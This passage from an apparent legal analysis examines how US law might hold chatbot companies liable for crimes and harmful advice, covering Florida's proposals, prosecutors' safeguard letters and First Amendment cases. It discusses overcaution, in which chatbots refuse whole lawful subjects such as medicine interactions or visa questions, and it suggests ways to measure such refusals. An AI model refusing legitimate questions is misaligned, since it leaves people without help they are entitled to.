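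The broadest such law would punish a company whenever its chatbot "participates" in a crime, regardless of what anyone knew. Uthmeier's description comes close to this. He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but that the company that built it and collected the subscription can be. A chatbot company cannot read every answer, just as a bookseller cannot read every book. If the First Amendment covers chatbot output, the company could therefore cite *Smith v. California*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish booksellers who did not know what their books contained.

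"Practical control" also does little to identify who was at fault, because it describes a company's power over a system, not what the company knew about a crime. At a briefing in Congress two weeks later, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked which company in the chain should be liable, according to a transcript from the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). One firm may build the model, another may deploy it, and a third may supply its safety rules. Florida's wording could cover all three. It might also cover a shop that added another company's chatbot to its website, because the shop would own or distribute the tool that gave the answer.

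Uthmeier also wants Florida's Board of Medicine to act against chatbots for practising medicine without a licence. *Chiles* makes it harder to defend a rule that favours some medical opinions, but Gorsuch said that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs to practise. Florida could argue that it is only enforcing those qualifications. That argument would be convincing if a chatbot prescribed drugs, but much weaker if the state used it to stop a chatbot from explaining a diagnosis, which a friend without a licence is allowed to do.

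### The prosecutors' letters

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letter, including all five New York City district attorneys, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to withhold information that could help with gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot end by claiming to be role-playing. They also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental-health teams.

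The letters do not create a crime, so they have no required mental state. A company may accept or refuse the requests, and a private company does not violate the First Amendment by choosing what its chatbot will discuss. A free-speech problem would arise if the prosecutors threatened to charge companies that refused. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use such pressure to make private businesses suppress others' speech. A request for meetings is far from coercion, but a company may feel more pressure from a prosecutor's letter than from a charity's.

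The letters may matter more as evidence. A developer that ignores a specific warning will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about the danger. That would help a plaintiff prove negligence, or a prosecutor prove recklessness under a new law, but it would not prove purpose. Human review would have a larger effect, because an employee who read a user's plan could supply the knowledge that is missing when only software handles the conversation.

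### Harm without a remedy and questions without answers

A purpose rule can leave an injured person with nobody to hold responsible. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that his visa lasts another year, and he overstays and loses his chance to return to the United States. Nobody wanted him to overstay, so no one is guilty under clause (iv). If a court also treats the answer like a sentence in the mushroom book, he may have no civil claim either. The company would keep his subscription fee, and he would bear the whole loss from its mistake. The result is harsher when a chatbot's advice leads a user to shoot a stranger, because the stranger had no chance to judge the advice.

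Lower standards would cause a different problem. Tone argues that developers facing broad liability would avoid it with blunt methods, including refusing to discuss whole subjects, because they cannot review answers one at a time. He expects practical questions to be affected first, such as how to identify a tooth cavity or which chemicals to use in a bathroom. Some of those refusals would be dangerous. A parent may need to know at once whether two medicines are lethal together, although a poisoner could ask the same thing. A chatbot that will not discuss visa overstays could also harm someone who can obtain lawful status only by remaining in the country.

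Tone's forecast of what companies would do is plausible, but it does not measure what they have done. Refusals alone would not confirm it, because chatbots already refuse many requests for reasons unrelated to criminal liability. ChatGPT's refusals to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, came before any state had adopted a law like the one Uthmeier wants. A better test would ask the same chatbot the same lawful questions about immigration, medicine and law before and after a state lowered its standard, and compare the results with those from a state that had not changed its law. Researchers would also need to count vague answers, since a chatbot can avoid a question without openly refusing to answer it.

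How many lawful answers are lost probably depends heavily on what the company must know to be liable. Under a recklessness rule, a developer might protect itself by refusing everyone who asks about overstaying a visa. If the rule required knowledge of a particular user's unlawful plan, the developer could refuse that user and keep answering others. Negligence claims could then cover careless design if the plaintiff proved an injury and a breach of duty. Combining the knowledge rule with negligence claims would probably preserve more lawful answers than Florida's broadest version and leave fewer victims without a remedy than a purpose rule.

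Under a knowledge rule, a company can reduce its risk of prosecution by reading fewer conversations. The doctrine of wilful blindness would probably not apply to a company that had never built an alert for suspected crimes. A state could require companies to monitor dangerous conversations, but employees would then read the private questions of many people who had planned nothing unlawful.
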